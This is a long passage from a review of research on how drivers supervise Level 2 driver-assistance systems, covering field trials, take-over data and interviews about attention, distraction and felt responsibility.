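Evidence on very rare targets comes from a baggage-search game. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used data from millions of searches, far more than any laboratory could collect. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that 30 of the 78 forbidden items appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and that players found these only 27% of the time. Their detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players presumably also had less practice at recognising the rarest items. Owners of Level 2 cars are in a similar position, since each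 particular way the car can fail is rarer than failures in general.

Some airports project false threat images into live scans so that screeners regularly find something, to try to counter the tendency to miss rare targets. In experiments on similar methods, bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, led people to find more of the rare targets later, but also to raise more false alarms. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, researchers scattered known targets through a letter-search task and told people how they had done. People then missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often the scattered targets matched the real ones, so a screener who often sees projected knives may not get much better at finding bombs. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having each image screened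 twice.

### Feedback on the road

Caruso and colleagues also found that rarity has a larger effect when people learn after every decision whether they were right. Most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, which makes people more inclined to say so next time. Caruso and colleagues therefore warn that laboratory studies may overstate the effect for jobs in which people get little feedback, such as reading medical scans. In one experiment they cite, people searched road scenes for hazards, and rarity made them more reluctant to report a hazard only if they got feedback.

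It isn't obvious which of these conditions is closer to driving. Nobody tells drivers after each bend whether they judged it correctly, but a driver who does nothing and arrives safely has, in effect, been told that doing nothing was right. In a Level 2 car this feedback is also misleading, because drivers get it whether they saw a hazard and trusted the car to handle it or missed the hazard altogether. An owner with a good system may get this feedback for months. If it works like laboratory feedback, rarity would have a large effect on supervision, but nobody in this literature seems to have tested that.

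### Frequent hazards and imposed boredom

Simulator studies can overestimate how well people detect hazards because hazards are so common in them. In Mishler and Chen's video, a car crossed the centre line every 40 seconds on average. People who have just seen one hazard have good reason to expect another, much like the screeners after their fourth set of bags. The Munich simulator drives fit this pattern, since drivers who were used to announced limits reacted faster to the silent failure.

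The same studies can also underestimate performance, because participants aren't allowed to do what they normally do to stay alert. The two errors don't cancel out predictably. A session with constant hazards and no conversation could overstate both how much drivers detect in the first ten minutes and how fast their detection declines.

For an owner in the tenth month, the rarity of failures is probably a more serious problem than the decline in detection during a drive. In both Greenlee's follow-up and Mishler and Chen's experiment, detection fell during the first half-hour or so and then roughly levelled off. A commuter with a 25-minute drive would go through part of that decline and, if breaks work as they did for Mackworth's participants, recover before the drive home. But expectations about how often the car fails carry over from one trip to the next.

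Rarity is also much harder to reproduce. Caruso and colleagues note that most experiments on rare targets used rates between 2% and 5%, and few went below 1%. If a car misses a hazard once in 100 hours, researchers who want to see how drivers respond to 50 such hazards need 5,000 hours of driving, or more than 6,600 sessions of 45 minutes. Recordings of people driving their own cars can supply that many hours, but researchers then can't control which hazards occur or when.

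## Weeks and months of everyday driving

In a **naturalistic study** of driving, researchers fit a car with cameras and data recorders, and the driver uses it as usual, without assigned tasks. After a few weeks, the researchers have many hours of video in which almost nothing happens, which is much closer to an owner's experience than a simulator session with five failures.

Such studies can reveal **behavioural adaptation**, changes in behaviour that follow a system's introduction and that its designers did not intend. *Exploring Driver Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation (L2)*, by Klauer, Han and colleagues, describes risk allostasis theory, which predicts such changes. The theory holds that drivers try to keep the difficulty of driving within a range that suits them. When a car takes over the steering and speed, driving becomes easier, so they add difficulty by going faster, following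 more closely or doing something else at the same time. If the theory is right, drivers' behaviour in their first hour with a system is a poor guide to how they will behave once they know how easy it makes driving.

### Four weeks in a Volvo

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has run several month-long trials with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the first, ten volunteers borrowed a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) counted drivers as disengaged when they were handling electronics or had both hands off the wheel.

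*Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (IIHS, 2020) originally reported that drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the beginning. IIHS later found errors in how coders had labelled the video, and after recoding, drivers were more than three times as likely to show those signs.

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), published as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, extended the trial to 29 drivers in three groups. Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the trial. Group A, the original ten drivers, drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after both. The table shows how much of their time on highways drivers spent on things like using a phone, adjusting the car's controls, eating or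 grooming.

| | Weeks 1–2: manual | Weeks 1–2: Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4: manual | Weeks 3–4: Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Group B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Group C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In groups A and B, the order of the two conditions reversed. After two weeks, researchers would have concluded that drivers are less distracted with assistance than without it, and after four weeks that they are more distracted. A result from early use can therefore lack even relative validity for later use with the same car, roads and drivers.

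The evidence for this reversal is thin, however. In weeks three and four, group A drove with Pilot Assist for only 1.0 hour in total and group B for 0.6 hours. Group B's 24.7% therefore amounts to about nine minutes, and one driver eating a meal could account for much of it. For all activities combined, the rise was statistically significant only in group B, and even there the data are compatible with odds of distraction anywhere from 1.2 to 16 times as high as in the first two weeks.

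Group C drove with Pilot Assist for almost 26 hours, and from the start its drivers were distracted for about a third of that time. Their software differed from the other groups', and so did their recruitment and training. Reagan and colleagues had recruited them because they drove at least 100 miles a week on highways, and had trained them with more emphasis on the systems' benefits and less on the limits. They also used Pilot Assist for 18 hours in the first two weeks. If they adapted within a few days, comparing one two-week period with the next would not show it.

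### Learning when the reminders come

In *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025), 14 people who had never used a Level 2 system drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers' attention only through the turning force of their hands on the wheel. If it sensed none for a while, two grey hands appeared on the screen with a flashing blue light. If the driver did nothing, the car added one tone and then two. Finally it sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. Drivers could usually end the sequence before that by nudging the wheel.

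According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the 14 drivers covered just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. They typically responded within about three seconds, and about half a second faster after the first week.

| Measure | Change from the first week to the fourth |
|---|---|
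| First reminders per 1,000 miles | Up 26% |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | Down 64% |

Drivers spent more of the time around each reminder looking away from the road, doing something else or driving with both hands off the wheel. They also took their hands off again sooner after a reminder stopped. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the sequence and found "windows of opportunity" within it for other activities.

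Suppose Tesla had used escalated reminders to measure drivers' control. In the first week, an escalation probably meant that a driver was absorbed in something else or did not yet know what the car required, and a quick response was a fairly good sign that the driver was ready to drive. By the fourth week, a quick response could also come from a driver who had learned to nudge the wheel and go back to a phone. The score improved by 64%, but drivers' attention did not. In Brunswik's terms, the cue lost much of its validity, partly because drivers learned from the reminders how to end them.

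The sensor also detected drivers' hands poorly. About half of the reminders appeared while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel, presumably without turning it enough. Owners who get a false reminder about every six miles have good reason to learn to nudge the wheel to stop it, even if they are watching the road.

Mueller and colleagues coded the video only from ten seconds before each reminder sequence to ten seconds after it, so the study doesn't show that drivers became less attentive overall. The fall in escalations is based on 72 events, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 that ended in a lockout. Drivers may also have become safer in one respect. IIHS notes that crash risk grows with the length of a lapse, so several short lapses may be better than one long one. But it adds that if short lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little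 use.

Drivers don't seem to learn this with every system. *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions* (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier study of 120 drivers whose response times to requests to hold the wheel did not change over four weeks. In the first week, some drivers deliberately ignored the requests to find out what the car would do.

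Cameras that check gaze, which UN Regulation No 171 in effect requires, would detect a driver who nudges the wheel while reading. But drivers can learn the timing of gaze warnings too. In the Munich simulator drives, the total time drivers looked away stayed about the same with these warnings, while individual glances seemed to get longer.

### One test, six to eight weeks apart

The trials in Volvos and Teslas recorded what drivers did with their hands and eyes, but not how much attention they had to spare. *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023), a University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, measured spare attention in the same drivers before and after weeks of using Level 2 assistance. The 30 drivers had never used such assistance and commuted on a highway for at least 40 minutes a day.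 Each borrowed a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac for six to eight weeks. Before and after, they drove two highways near Salt Lake City with a researcher in the car, once manually and once with assistance. I-15 is straight, with five lanes in each direction, while I-80 winds through mountains.

During these drives, participants did the Detection Response Task, a standard test of how much attention a person has left over from driving. A device on the forearm vibrated every three to five seconds, and the driver responded by pressing a button worn on one finger against the steering wheel.

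| Mean response time | Before: manual | Before: assisted | After: manual | After: assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15 (straight) | 431 ms | 476 ms | 419 ms | 439 ms |
| I-80 (winding) | 435 ms | 483 ms | 434 ms | 479 ms |

Strayer and colleagues took a slower response to mean more attention to driving. Attention is limited, so the more driving takes up, the less is left for the vibration. In a parked car, the same people responded in 354 milliseconds, about 100 milliseconds faster than on the road. On this reading, drivers new to assistance gave the road more attention with it than without it. Six to eight weeks later, the difference on I-15 had shrunk from 45 to 20 milliseconds, which suggests the extra attention had faded. The difference on I-80 had barely changed.

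But a slow response shows only that the driver's attention was not on the vibration. In the first session, drivers may have been watching the car's display or wondering what the steering would do next. Drowsy or daydreaming drivers would also respond slowly. Daydreaming is not a convincing explanation of these results, because it should increase as drivers get used to the car, and the difference shrank. The researchers also recorded brain activity and found no reliable difference between manual and assisted driving in their measures of mental effort and visual engagement.

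Part of the difference could come from where drivers had their hands. A driver who is steering already has a hand on the wheel, while one using assistance may be holding it loosely or not at all, and has to reach for it before pressing the button.

The improvement on I-15 is ambiguous in a way that matters more for control, because the Detection Response Task cannot distinguish between two explanations. After six weeks, drivers may have paid less attention to the road, or they may have watched it just as well with less effort, as people do once they no longer have to think about changing gear.

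The evidence is also weaker than the amount of data suggests. Strayer and colleagues analysed about 58,000 vibrations on the road, but from only 30 people. Their statistical model allowed for some drivers being faster than others, but not for assistance or practice affecting some drivers more than others, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are. Even with this model, the evidence that the difference between assisted and manual driving shrank more on I-15 than on I-80 was modest (p = 0.02).

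### Manual driving by choice or by instruction

Between the two tests, cameras recorded the drivers' commutes. Strayer and colleagues encouraged drivers to use assistance whenever they felt comfortable, except on one randomly chosen day each week, when they had to drive manually. This gave three kinds of driving to compare: assisted, manual by choice and manual by instruction.

Drivers used their phones more with each week of the study, and the rise was about the same in all three conditions. Warnings from the car also became more frequent among the drivers who received them. Texting was more common during assisted driving than when drivers had chosen to drive manually, but not reliably more common than on days when they had to drive manually.

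The likely reason is that drivers used assistance less when driving was difficult, for example in heavy traffic, bad weather or roadworks. They probably also put their phones down then. To see how much this could matter, suppose a driver texts for 10% of the time on easy stretches and 2% on difficult ones, whether or not assistance is on. Easy stretches make up 70% of the commute. The driver uses assistance for 90% of the easy driving and 20% of the difficult driving.

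| Invented example | Share of this driving that is easy | Time spent texting |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | 91% | 9.3% |
| Manual by choice | 23% | 3.8% |
| Manual by instruction | 70% | 7.6% |

Assistance has no effect on texting in this example, yet the driver appears to text more than twice as much with it as without it. Texting on days of instructed manual driving falls between the two, as it did in Utah.

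This probably explains part of the clash with the Institute's results. Reagan and colleagues let their volunteers choose when to use Pilot Assist and when to drive manually, so the gap between Group C's 32% and 15% could partly reflect where drivers switched the system on. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding ordinary roads and speeds below 25 mph, but their data still included difficult traffic and roadworks. They suggest a different explanation, that people who drive a lot on highways may have more attention to spare. The Utah drivers also commuted on highways, though, so the choice of comparison seems a better explanation.

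Where drivers chose to use the system doesn't explain everything. In group B, distraction fell during manual driving but more than tripled with Pilot Assist, and drivers would have had to change where they used the system a great deal to produce that. The Utah results also don't rule out a harmful effect of assistance. With 30 drivers, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that there is none, and no comparison group drove the same cars for six weeks without assistance. Strayer and colleagues suggest that drivers simply became comfortable doing other things in these cars, but drivers who get used to texting with assistance on may also keep doing it on manual days. Assistance would then have increased phone use in both modes, and comparing the modes would not reveal it.

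### Two or more months

Stapel and colleagues' Dutch study avoided this last problem by starting with a month of manual driving, before anyone had used the assistance. Twenty people drove an instrumented car for that month and then for about two months with assistance. The researchers could determine whether assistance was on for only ten of them, who drove Teslas and BMWs.

The researchers had hoped to use head position to infer whether drivers were looking at the road or at something unrelated to driving. Their software classified only 69% of cases correctly, so they instead measured how far drivers turned their heads from side to side. The result again depended on the comparison. With assistance on, drivers turned their heads about as far as in the manual month, but less far than in the manual driving they chose later, when they may have been changing lanes.

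Head movement did not change consistently as drivers gained experience with assistance. This is weak evidence that their attention stayed the same, because a driver whose head is still could be watching the car in front or lost in thought. Stapel and colleagues also describe a ten-month study of 17 drivers. With assistance on, these drivers looked at the centre of the road slightly less of the time, but their glances at the road were longer.

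Klauer and colleagues, from Virginia Tech and the US road safety regulator, reanalyzed the study of 120 drivers that Stapel and colleagues describe. The original analysis found that drivers did other things about 60% of the time, with or without assistance. Klauer and colleagues used the 82 drivers who had enough assisted driving and divided that driving into the first three hours, the next five and the rest. They also separated tasks that raise the risk of a crash, like texting, from harmless ones, like adjusting the radio. Over the three phases, risky tasks became more common when assistance was on and less common when it was available but off.

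Averaging over the whole month and all kinds of task may therefore have hidden a change. But in this comparison, too, drivers chose when to drive manually. If they gradually learn to keep manual driving for difficult stretches, risky tasks will become rarer in manual driving and more common in assisted driving, even if drivers' habits around those tasks haven't changed.

The Virginia Tech study also included 33 people who had owned their cars for several months to over a year. Like the new users, these owners looked away from the road for longer with assistance on. Both groups also drove faster with it, owners by 2.7 mph and new users by 4.6 mph, as risk allostasis theory predicts. The smaller difference among owners doesn't show that the effect wears off, because the owners were different people in different cars and more often chose speeds at least 10 mph over the limit.

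Klauer and colleagues expected most adaptation to happen in the first hours of use. If so, a month is long enough to observe most of it, but an hour-long simulator session is not. However, the Utah drivers' phone use kept rising over six to eight weeks, which suggests a slower process.

### Take-overs on ordinary roads

Some everyday take-overs begin with a request, and researchers can time these much as they would in a simulator. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer followed 14 people who each drove a Cadillac with Super Cruise for a month. Super Cruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on mapped highways while a camera tracks the direction of their heads. The system switched itself off 265 times in 5,514 miles, about once every 21 miles.

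Drivers took 2.4 seconds on average to take over if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one hand was on it. Both times are shorter than the simulator average of 2.72 seconds, but in 89% of cases cruise control stayed on and drivers only had to steer. Just after the system switched off, the share of glances at the road fell from 83% to 68%, and the share at the instrument cluster rose from 8% to 27%. Pipkorn's drivers in Sweden had also looked down at the instruments when asked to take over, so that result seems to hold in everyday use. However, Super Cruise drivers got a request every 21 miles, which gave them far more practice than drivers would get with a system that fails twice a year.

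The driver of a Level 2 car usually starts the take-over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* presents ADAS-TO, a data set of 16,446 take-overs by 364 drivers in 99 car models. Each clip covers the ten seconds before the assistance switches off and the ten seconds after. The researchers reviewed the videos and kept 6,206 take-overs in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. They excluded those in which the driver was about to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, because such take-overs are planned, not responses to a problem.

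In 65.6% of the take-overs that involved braking or steering, drivers began to act before the assistance switched off. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, which is little evidence of foresight. In many cars, pressing the brake switches the assistance off, so the lead partly reflects how quickly the car registers the press.

Take-over time has no obvious starting point in such cases. In a simulator, it is measured from the take-over request, but here there is often no request, and a car ahead that gradually slows down does not become a hazard at any particular moment. It could be measured from when the driver notices the problem, but no instrument in these cars records that. A driver who brakes late may have noticed the problem late, or noticed it early and waited for the car to deal with it, as many of Victor and colleagues' drivers seem to have done.

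Measurement should also continue past the driver's first action, because a driver could have an excellent take-over time and still be in growing danger. In 2,031 of the take-overs, the car was closing in on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision (how long the two cars would take to collide if neither changed speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch.

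### Braking and looming

The ADAS-TO researchers therefore studied how hard drivers brake as well as when they start. What matters here is **looming**, the visual expansion of an object as it gets closer. They calculate it as

looming = closing speed / gap

If a driver is 30 metres behind another car and closing at 5 metres per second, looming is 5/30, or about 0.17 per second, which means the image of the car ahead is growing by about 17% a second. Looming is also one divided by the time to collision, which is six seconds here. Drivers could respond to looming without estimating either the distance or the speed of the car ahead.

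The researchers fitted a formula to 822 take-overs:

braking = 3.21 × speed^0.74 × gap^−0.22 × looming

Speed is in metres per second, the gap in metres and braking in m/s². At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), it gives these values for a car closing in at 5 metres per second:

| Gap | Time to collision | Looming | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 12 s | 0.08 per second | 1.2 m/s² |
| 30 m | 6 s | 0.17 per second | 2.7 m/s² |
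| 15 m | 3 s | 0.33 per second | 6.4 m/s² |

The researchers tested the formula on drivers whose data they had not used to fit it. Given the actual movements of the car ahead, it reproduced the gap over the next five seconds with a typical error of 1.3 metres. A standard model of how people follow other cars did about as well. The researchers assumed that braking is proportional to looming, and drivers may well use other cues too.

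The researchers also used the formula to estimate what a human driver would have done just before the take-over. For each moment, they simulated one second of human driving and compared the resulting looming with what the assisted car had allowed. Drivers were more likely to take over when the assisted car had let the car ahead loom more than the simulated driver would have. Each extra 0.01 per second raised the odds of a take-over in the next quarter of a second by about 20%.

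Researchers could perhaps measure take-over time from the moment looming exceeds what a human driver would normally allow. It would then show how long a supervisor tolerates a car that is braking too little, which is close to what control means at Level 2. So far, though, adding this excess looming to predictions of who will take over has raised their accuracy only from 0.756 to 0.765, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

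ADAS-TO contains only take-overs that happened, so a driver who never noticed that the car was failing to brake would not appear in it. The clips show the road ahead but not the driver's face. Many recordings come from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driving system, and share their drives. They probably know more about the limits of driver assistance than most owners. The data are good evidence of how drivers intervene, but not of how often they fail to or whether they become slower to intervene over the months.

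### Volunteers, older cars and few crashes

In most of these trials, people drove a borrowed car and knew that cameras were recording them. They also got more training than most buyers do, about an hour and a half in each of the IIHS and Utah trials. Strayer and colleagues excluded people with a recent at-fault accident, and Gershon and colleagues excluded anyone with a police-reported crash in the past year. Participants were therefore probably more careful than ordinary owners, so the trials may understate how distracted owners are.

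The cars also date from 2017 to 2020, and their systems have changed since. The systems changed during the trials too; Mueller and colleagues list twelve versions of Tesla's software during theirs. The exact timing of a 2020 reminder is of little use to a designer now, but the finding that drivers learn the timing will likely hold for longer.

Crashes are too rare to study in trials of this size. If assisted cars crashed once every 500,000 miles (an invented figure), the 14 Tesla drivers would have had about a 2% chance of a crash in their 12,000 miles with Autopilot. Researchers would need about 40 such trials to expect one crash, and many more to find out whether drivers who looked away more also crashed more.

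So the link between distraction and danger in assisted driving remains uncertain. Reagan and colleagues point out that, all else equal, eating or using a phone should be safer when the car is steering and keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead than when it isn't. Whether assistance makes driving safer overall depends on how much more drivers do these things because of it, and on how often they have to intervene while distracted.

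## What users say about motives and responsibility

In the month-long trials, cameras recorded when drivers picked up a phone or took their hands off the wheel, but not why. A driver who looks away because the road is empty will probably look back when traffic appears, but one who looks away because the car has never failed may not. To tell these drivers apart, researchers have to ask them, or at least consider what they stand to gain and lose.

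### What participants and owners have at stake

*Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance* (2020) describes a typical experiment on taking back control, in which 32 students each earned $30 for 60 to 75 minutes at a desktop simulator. Their situation differed from a vehicle owner's in several ways, which do not all bias the results in the same direction.

| | Participant | Owner | How the study may mislead |
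|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for being there | Earns money for an hour's work | Has paid for relief from driving | Drivers look more willing to supervise |
| Observation | Knows that researchers are recording | Is often alone | Drivers look more attentive |
| Instructions | Heard them minutes ago | Accepted the maker's terms, perhaps months ago | Drivers look more attentive |
| Time pressure | Has nowhere to be | May be late, or tired and keen to get home | Drivers look more patient and alert |
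| Danger | Cannot be hurt | Could be injured or killed | Drivers look less careful |
| Legal duty | Faces no penalty | Faces fines and liability | Drivers look less careful |

An owner wants relief from driving on every trip, but may think about crashing only when something looks dangerous. So over months without incident, the motives for looking away probably influence owners more than the motives for watching. If so, a simulator session will tend to overstate how well owners supervise, though it could still understate how fast they take over once they see danger.

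The same experiment can also affect participants in different ways. In *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024), people played pedestrians in virtual reality. Some felt more responsible because they knew they were in a study, while others took more risks because nothing could hit them.

Researchers sometimes use money to make up for the lack of real danger in a simulator. In *Situational Awareness, Drivers Trust in Automated Driving Systems and Secondary Task Performance* (2019), participants competed for cash bonuses. They earned one point for each secondary task they completed and lost 25 for hitting a stopped vehicle or forcing the car to brake at the last minute. If we ignore a smaller penalty for getting too close, another task was worth doing if it raised the chance of a collision by less than 4 percentage points. Few drivers would knowingly accept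 that risk to read a text message. The bonuses may help researchers compare two designs, but researchers can't use them to tell how often owners will look away.

Instructions are another way to make participants careful. In *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), researchers told participants to pay attention and always be ready to take control, and added an incentive to make them take crashes seriously. This probably makes them supervise better, but the experiment then measures what drivers do when someone has just given them a reason to supervise.

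### Interviews with Tesla users

*Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analyses 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. Both are Level 2 systems, but FSD Beta also made turns and changed lanes on city streets. Nordhoff had collected 103 interviews over Zoom, averaging 78 minutes each, for research on why drivers switch automation off. The researchers left out four that were in German.

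To assess tracking (whether the car responds to the relevant people's reasons), they looked at four safety features: emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring. They searched the transcripts for passages about each feature and asked whether it worked as Tesla describes and whether the driver felt safe with it or trusted it.

Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring met both conditions in more than 80% of the passages about them. Results for emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. One driver credited the car with preventing a crash, while another had to steer around a piece of wood the car had not detected. Drivers sometimes disliked a feature even when it worked as Tesla intended, as when a car braked hard for someone turning about 200 metres ahead.

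Overtrust can count as a success under these criteria. One driver trusted the car to stay in its lane and therefore paid less attention to its position. Suryana and colleagues list this under successful tracking because the feature worked and the driver trusted it, even though the driver was supervising the car less.

Tracing concerns whether someone understands the system and can answer for it. Suryana and colleagues chose the driver as that person because Tesla assigns responsibility to drivers. They then turned Tesla's instructions into criteria.

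| Criterion | What drivers mentioned, and how many did so |
|---|---|
| Keeping hands on the wheel | Both hands: 39. One hand: 13. Depends on the system: 16 |
| Staying alert | Watching the surroundings: 17. Highway driving: 7. Depends on the system: 26 |
| Being ready to correct the car | Using the wheel: 19. Using the pedals: 10. Depends on the system: 28 |
| Keeping responsibility | Agreeing that the driver is responsible: 19 |

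Drivers could mention several themes or none, so the numbers are not survey percentages, and the other 80 drivers did not necessarily deny responsibility. The interviewer asked about "your hands" rather than both hands, so some of the 39 may have meant only one hand.

The reasons drivers gave are more informative than the counts. One kept their hands on the wheel because the law requires it, and another "mostly so I don't get dinged". A third used one hand, with just enough force to register on the sensor. A fourth held the bottom of the wheel so that their hands would stop it early if the car swerved. A sensor could give the same reading for all four, but only the last driver described choosing a grip in order to take control.

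Drivers generally reported being more alert and better prepared with FSD Beta than with Autopilot. One let their guard down with Autopilot because it had made fewer mistakes, and described "enjoying the ride versus driving". Suryana and colleagues conclude that readiness falls as confidence rises, which fits UNECE's expectation that drivers will watch a better system less closely. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on highways and FSD Beta often in cities, where there is more to watch for with any system, so the interviews can't separate the effect of the system from the effect of the road.

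The only theme the researchers found on responsibility was agreement that the driver is responsible. One driver expected to lose in court if they blamed Autopilot. However, the researchers kept only themes that at least five drivers mentioned, so they would have dropped an objection that four people shared. Accepting blame in an interview also differs from feeling responsible on a quiet road. Some drivers in the group accepted responsibility, and some admitted to not paying full attention.

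Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control. They argue that telling drivers they are responsible isn't enough to keep them attentive, and that designers must do more to keep them engaged.

### Feeling safe and being in control

Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Delft, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, includes this study as chapter 6. Chapter 5 uses the same interviews to compare drivers' feelings with whether the car accelerated, braked, changed lanes and kept its lane as they wanted. The numbers of passages below are totals across these four tasks.

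| Driver's feeling | Car did what the driver wanted | Car did not |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Whenever drivers felt unsafe, the car had failed to do what they wanted. But drivers also felt safe in 13 of the 50 passages about safety that described such a failure. A carmaker that relied on safety complaints would therefore miss about a quarter of these failures.

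Drivers felt safe despite a failure for different reasons. One felt safe because they kept a foot near the accelerator, ready to override sudden braking. Another had come to believe that the car made clever decisions after it moved into a lane that didn't look faster but turned out to be. Both might give the same score for perceived safety on a questionnaire, although the second has less reason to intervene next time.

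The link between drivers feeling unsafe and the car failing is partly a result of the method. The researchers judged what the car had done from the same passages in which drivers described their feelings, and someone explaining why they felt unsafe will naturally mention something the car did wrong. An independent record of the car's behaviour would test the link better.

### Does feeling responsible require danger?

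Suryana's dissertation comes with a list of propositions for debate. One is that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible during automated driving is to ensure that they continuously see the situation as potentially hazardous. Suryana bases this proposition on chapters 5 and 6.

Chapters 5 and 6 support a weaker claim, because neither measures how responsible drivers feel from moment to moment. Chapter 5 concerns safety and trust, and chapter 6 finds that drivers are less alert and less prepared when the risk seems low. A driver can feel fully responsible and still daydream, or watch closely out of fear while blaming the manufacturer for the danger.

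Chapter 7 provides more direct evidence, from a simulator experiment with 24 people from Delft's student and research community, who each received a €10 voucher. They wore a virtual-reality headset and steered past slower traffic at a fixed 50 km/h. They completed one manual drive, then eight with automation. In four of these, the driver and the car steered together. In the other four, the car steered until the driver turned the wheel hard enough to switch the automation off for a second. Once in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning.

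After each drive, participants rated how responsible they had felt. The ratings did not differ significantly between the two kinds of automation, although participants felt more in control when steering together with the car. In written answers, some said they felt more responsible while overtaking and less on straight roads or in light traffic, as the proposition predicts.

Besides hazard, a driver's role and physical control may affect how responsible they feel, though a few written comments can't establish how much. One participant knew they were responsible even when they were not actively steering. Another felt less responsible when the car forced them into a movement. Participants also mentioned legal and moral accountability, and unfamiliarity with the system.

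This simulator is also poorly suited to testing what happens when danger seems remote. Every automated drive contained a failure, so after the first few, participants had good reason to expect another. A better test would give one group a failure in every drive and another group many drives without any, then ask both how responsible they felt during an uneventful stretch.

Even that test would vary only the chance of a failure. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025) notes that without the feel of motion, people in a simulator may misjudge speed and feel less urgency. Failures on the road are rare but can kill, and a simulator can make them frequent and harmless. If felt responsibility depends on perceived hazard, people in a simulator could feel too much or too little of it, depending on whether they respond more to the frequency of failures or to their severity.

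The proposition would also create a problem for designers, because drivers who always see danger in a car that rarely fails are overestimating it. Extra warnings could encourage this, but they would take away much of the relief that owners paid for, and owners would probably learn to discount them. Clear take-over requests and a continuing role in steering look more promising for keeping drivers involved. On Pipkorn's test track, drivers with one or the other avoided the object that 21 supervising drivers had hit. However, Pipkorn didn't measure how responsible these drivers felt, and a request may itself make them see danger.

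The same simulator experiment gives little support for using driving data to infer how responsible drivers feel. Suryana and co-workers expected drivers to feel more responsible the more often they took over and the further they departed from the car's planned path, but neither link was significant. Participants who reacted later also reported more control, although the researchers had expected them to report less.

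### Habits in everyday driving

The Tesla users all had systems from one manufacturer, and many were testing an unfinished one. In *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026) held one-hour telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers, aged 19 to 78, who had a more ordinary mix of cars. The cars' features ranged from reversing cameras to lane keeping, so many of the answers concern simpler aids than Level 2 systems. The researchers found four kinds of behavioural adaptation.

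Drivers mentioned loss of skill mainly when talking about parking. One said that his wife could no longer reverse-park properly when a garage lent her a car without a camera. Another, driving a son's car, forgot that it had no parking sensors and nearly hit a pole. These are believable accounts of dependence on an aid, but they are weak evidence that drivers forget how to brake or steer in an emergency.

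Changes in risk tolerance were sometimes small. A driver who normally stayed 10 km/h below the speed limit set adaptive cruise control at the limit. She said that her husband drove at about 120 km/h on rural roads with a 100 km/h limit because he expected the car to warn him and brake. That is her explanation of his motives, and he may have driven just as fast without the technology.

In one example of lower engagement, a driver stopped at traffic lights and couldn't remember how, then realised that adaptive cruise control had done it by following the car in front. Another time, there was no car in front, and the driver had to brake quickly for a red light. This driver also switched the system on when tired, despite knowing it would be better not to drive at all: "I've just got to get to where I'm going".

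Owners may rely on a system most when they are tired and least able to supervise it, whereas simulator volunteers usually arrive rested. Cameras in field studies could then record more drowsiness with assistance than without it, even if the system did not cause drowsiness.

Some drivers stopped checking their blind spot or speedometer because they expected the car to warn them. Others ignored warnings or turned them off, and one kept further from the car in front to avoid hearing them. Fewer warnings could therefore mean that people are driving more safely or that they have disabled the system.

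Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios suggest that growing trust leads to over-reliance, which then lowers engagement, raises risk tolerance and erodes skill. This is plausible, but they interviewed each driver only once, so they could not observe these changes in that order. Participants had owned their current car for 2.3 years on average, and some were trying to remember habits from long ago.

### How far to trust the answers

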